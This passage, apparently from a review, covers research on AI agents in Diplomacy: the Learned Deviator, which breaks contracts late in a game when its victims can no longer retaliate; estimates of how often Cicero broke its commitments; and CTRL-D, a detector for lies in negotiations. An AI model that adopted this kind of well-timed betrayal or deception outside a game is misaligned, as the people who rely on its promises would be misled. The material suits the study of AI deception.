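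Refusing further contracts removed much of the deviators' advantage, and in some line-ups all of it. Sanctions worked better, and when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the agents they had betrayed.

### The best time to break a contract

A deviator that takes every small gain triggers retaliation early. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from a breach exceeds one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it acts as a Conditional Deviator.

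The measure of retaliation is

ψ = min(Vⱼ, 1 − Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the deviator's chance of winning after the breach, and Vⱼ is that of its strongest contract partner. In the following examples, the deviator has a 55% chance. If the partner has 5% and everyone else has a combined 40%, ψ is 5%, because the partner is too weak to do much. If the partner has 40% and everyone else has 5%, ψ is again 5%, because a partner that strong already has strong reason to fight the leader. If the partner has 20% and everyone else has 25%, ψ is 20%, and a breach is more dangerous.

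The researchers tried a grid of thresholds, playing one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents. The table gives the results for the best thresholds under each protocol.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
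| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

Betrayal was most beneficial when it came more than four-fifths of the way through the game. The deviating agent won over half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it had waited for favourable positions before doing so and might have won many of those games anyway.

Its overall advantage was tiny. It won 1.7% more often than each opponent, or about 14.5% of games to their 14.2%. The researchers played more than 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds. With 40,000 games, the standard error on this advantage would be about 1.4%, so the advantage could be luck, especially as they report the best pair from the grid.

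Kramár and colleagues found it striking that people also often keep their promises until one crucial breach late in the game. They suggest that Diplomacy rewards this because a breach helps the deviator most when the victim can no longer respond. The finding fits Calhamer's advice to stab only when the attack overwhelms the victim. However, the researchers had chosen the two conditions that the deviator could use, and its opponents never forgave a breach. An earlier betrayal might have been worthwhile against more forgiving opponents.

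The value functions of Diplodocus and Cicero can also reward delaying a betrayal until the victim is too weak to retaliate, but they were learned from training games in which players held no lasting grudges.

The Learned Deviator also shows that an agent can keep nearly all its agreements without planning further ahead. It looks one turn ahead, like the Conditional Deviator, and differs only in its thresholds. The minimum gain it requires before breaking an agreement works like the break-even gain in piKL. But piKL derives that gain from how often people would betray in the position, while Kramár and colleagues tuned their minimum to the punishment that would follow a betrayal.

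The weakness of this deterrent is that sanctions also hurt the agent that imposes them. The Sanctioning Agents punished breaches because the researchers programmed them to. Kramár and colleagues found that agents free to learn might stop sanctioning, or start breaking contracts themselves, so cooperation could gradually erode. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a summary of the study, suggests repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system as further deterrents. Meta's tournaments with people had neither, because everyone played anonymously.

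### Extracting promises from messages

Agreements that people and Cicero make in English are harder to check than contracts. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* measured both broken commitments and persuasion in the same 24 games, in which people held 69 of the 168 seats and Cicero held the other 99. The human players marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

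To find promises, the researchers used abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what in a sentence. Annotators applied it to 8,878 utterances from earlier human games. About half contained no intended move. Only 598 specified one completely, because players leave out details that are obvious from the map. The researchers then trained a parser on these annotations, which raised its agreement with the annotators from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

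A program compared each promised order with the sender's final orders and flagged a broken commitment if that order was missing. Agreeing to someone else's proposal also counted as a promise. If England tells France that an English fleet is going to Spain but sends it to Brest, the program should flag the message. It flags nothing if England promises friendship and then takes Brest, because the message named no move.

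Experts checked 4,792 messages to test the program. It found 20 of the 28 broken commitments but also flagged 19 messages by mistake, so about half of its flags were wrong. The last column of the table corrects for these errors, on the assumption that the program's rates of missed commitments and mistaken flags are the same whoever wrote the messages.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
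|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

People broke commitments more often per message than Cicero did, and the correction widens the gap. But the correction relies on only 28 real cases, and Cicero's messages about moves may be easier or harder to parse than people's.

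Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did (205 versus 107). The difference nearly disappears if we count flags per player in each game, with 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people. The correction lowers Cicero's figure to 0.7 and leaves people's at 1.4. Cicero therefore broke its word no more often than people did, and perhaps half as often, but the detector is too inaccurate for us to tell which.

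The messages behind these figures include greetings, questions and chat, so none of the figures is the share of promises that a player broke. The program also looked back only one message, so it missed agreements that two players reached over a longer conversation.

### Broken commitments are rarely lies

For four of the games, the researchers compared the players' labels for 1,611 messages sent by people with experts' judgements of the same messages. The experts judged 16 of them deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. In one case, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. The French player agreed, marked the reply as true and then moved into Burgundy.

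The researchers conclude that people sometimes mean what they write and later decide to break their word. Some players may instead have labelled their messages carelessly. Still, the comparison suggests that people also commonly change plans after making a promise, as Meta's team said Cicero habitually did.

The players had also marked 72 messages as lies, but the experts did not judge them deceptive. Many human lies, such as a false promise to team up, concern relationships and don't show up in a single turn's orders.

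The study counts a breach as deception even if the sender changed plans honestly, because the recipient may have relied on the promise. Its rates therefore don't show whether Cicero planned any of its breaches. But the researchers logged Cicero's plan before each negotiation, and someone could compare those plans with the 53 flagged messages to people. If a plan already included the order that broke the promise, a later change of plan would be a less likely explanation.

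### People trusted Cicero less and lied to it more

People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. They were poor judges of both, and correctly identified only five lies in the messages between people.

People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. The paper gives rates of 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but both are shares of all the messages people sent. Dividing instead by the number of messages people sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero because they believed it did not hold grudges.

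People may have distrusted Cicero partly because they knew it was a program. They could usually tell which opponents were Cicero, and their accuracy rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, where 1 is perfect. But they may also have noticed deception that the detector could not detect, such as false excuses about missed messages.

### How much of Cicero's success came from talking

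Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Because it held 59% of the seats, it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong. It would then win 20 or more by chance only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was probably the stronger player. But its win rate makes its lead look larger than it was.

Cicero's advantage over people varied by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. As Italy, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. These gaps are imprecise because there were so few games, and some people played a country only a handful of times.

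*More Victories, Less Cooperation* attributes Cicero's wins to strategy instead of communication. Cicero seldom persuaded people to change their orders, and its style of communication hardly affected its results against copies of itself. These findings make the conclusion plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly in games with people. They proposed to do so by limiting Cicero to messages about moves and checking whether it won as often. Cicero could still coordinate attacks under that limit, so the test would measure only the value of its conversation beyond practical arrangements.

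### Using a value function to price a proposal

In 2025, the same group used Cicero's value function to look for lies. *Should I Trust You?* describes a detector called CTRL-D, which calculates three quantities for a proposal. Bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting if the sender kept its promise. Switch is what the recipient would lose if it accepted and the sender then betrayed it. Edge is what a sender planning a betrayal would gain if the recipient accepted.

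In the position with Belgium and Brest, suppose England asks France for support and promises to leave Brest alone. France could instead stay at home and guard Brest. The three values below count only the centres at the end of the turn.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bait for France | 20.6% with the deal kept, minus 21.3% for guarding Brest | −0.7 points |
| Switch for France | 20.6% with the deal kept, minus 15.4% if England takes Brest | 5.2 points |
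| Edge for England | 45.3% with French support, minus 33.3% without it | 12.0 points |

Because the bait is negative, France has little reason to accept, even if England is honest. England would need to offer more. The researchers call a deal with high values on all three measures too good to be true.

These values depend only on the position and the proposed moves, so they measure England's temptation to betray but not whether it intends to. CTRL-D therefore combines them with the text of the message in a classifier trained on lies that people labelled in earlier games.

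In a test on 1,000 human messages, 80 of them lies, CTRL-D flagged 20 as lies and was right about 19. Its one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia, in which Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, flagged nearly half of the messages and was right about less than 10% of those, barely better than picking messages at random.

CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of those, the program found no proposed moves to evaluate. When experts corrected the extracted moves for the other 20, the share of lies it caught rose only from 24% to 30%. The comparison did not include a version of the classifier that reads the text without the three values, so it is unclear how much the value function contributed.

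The researchers then ran CTRL-D on Meta's collection of games, which includes messages from people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and reviewers who compared the promises with the orders confirmed 73% of the flags. The paper doesn't separate Cicero's messages from people's, so readers can't tell from these figures how often Cicero deceived anyone.

### Human-like talk and kept promises are different things

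Several newer studies examine general-purpose language models, which have no planner like Cicero's. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline for style. It used a language model to label eight tactics, including apologies, compliments and reasoning, in 4,000 human games. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was strongest for talk about moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). The tactics did not necessarily cause the gains, since players in good positions may have more to discuss.

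Li and colleagues then had three language models write replies in 1,000 human negotiations. All three fell short of people in subtle social behaviour, such as offering reassurance. Training them on 18,420 messages from successful human negotiations made their style more human. But the models never submitted orders, and the study did not test Cicero or measure promise-keeping, so it does not show whether a model that learns to reassure allies as people do becomes less likely to attack them.

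Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play whole games and found signs that good relations can hold a player back. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their scoring scale in games without messages, but by only 0.65 in games with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspected that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from allies. They also measured how reliable four models were as partners, and found that some changed their behaviour sharply against stronger opponents.

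None of the counts taken from Diplomacy messages show how often a player could have gained by breaking a promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) addresses this by using small games with known payoffs, in which language models publicly announce a move and then choose one. The researchers can therefore list every opportunity to profit from a broken promise and see who benefits or suffers from each breach. But every game lasts one round, so the study can't show when a player would betray a long-standing ally.

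### No study has varied λ and counted stabs

A literature search found no study that varied λ and counted stabs. Jacob and colleagues varied λ over several orders of magnitude but measured only how well the agents scored and predicted human moves. The closest study is by Kramár and colleagues, who varied the gain an agent required before breaking a contract and recorded how often the best version broke one, but their agents had no human anchor. Neither their paper nor the papers on SearchBot, Diplodocus and Cicero report how the number of stabs changes with the planning horizon.

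Cicero would be a good subject for such a test, because its messages state agreements that researchers can check. They could save positions just after Cicero had promised something, then let it choose its orders at several values of λ with the conversation and networks unchanged. If the anchor made the promised action 90 times as likely as a stab, the gain needed to break the promise would be:

| λ for Cicero's own choice | Gain needed to break the promise |
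|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.45 points |
| 0.003 (Cicero's setting) | 1.35 points |
| 0.01 | 4.5 points |
| 0.03 | 13.5 points |

The test would show how many real opportunities to stab offer a gain of between 0.45 and 13.5 points. If most fall outside those limits, changing λ within its range would make little difference.

Duffy and colleagues have already run this kind of experiment by replaying one important turn between 30 and 120 times under different conditions, which takes about one-eightieth of the computation that full games would need. This experiment would need more than one position, because results from a single position might be peculiar to it. Researchers would need about 430 separate promises at each setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate of broken promises from a 10% rate.

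Testing the planning horizon would require full games. Researchers could compare a version of Cicero that makes a new plan every turn with one that keeps its plan for two or three turns unless an ally attacks it. Both versions would need the same networks and the same λ. Researchers would have to count the stabs each version made and suffered, since an agent that sticks to an alliance for longer also gives its ally more time to betray it.
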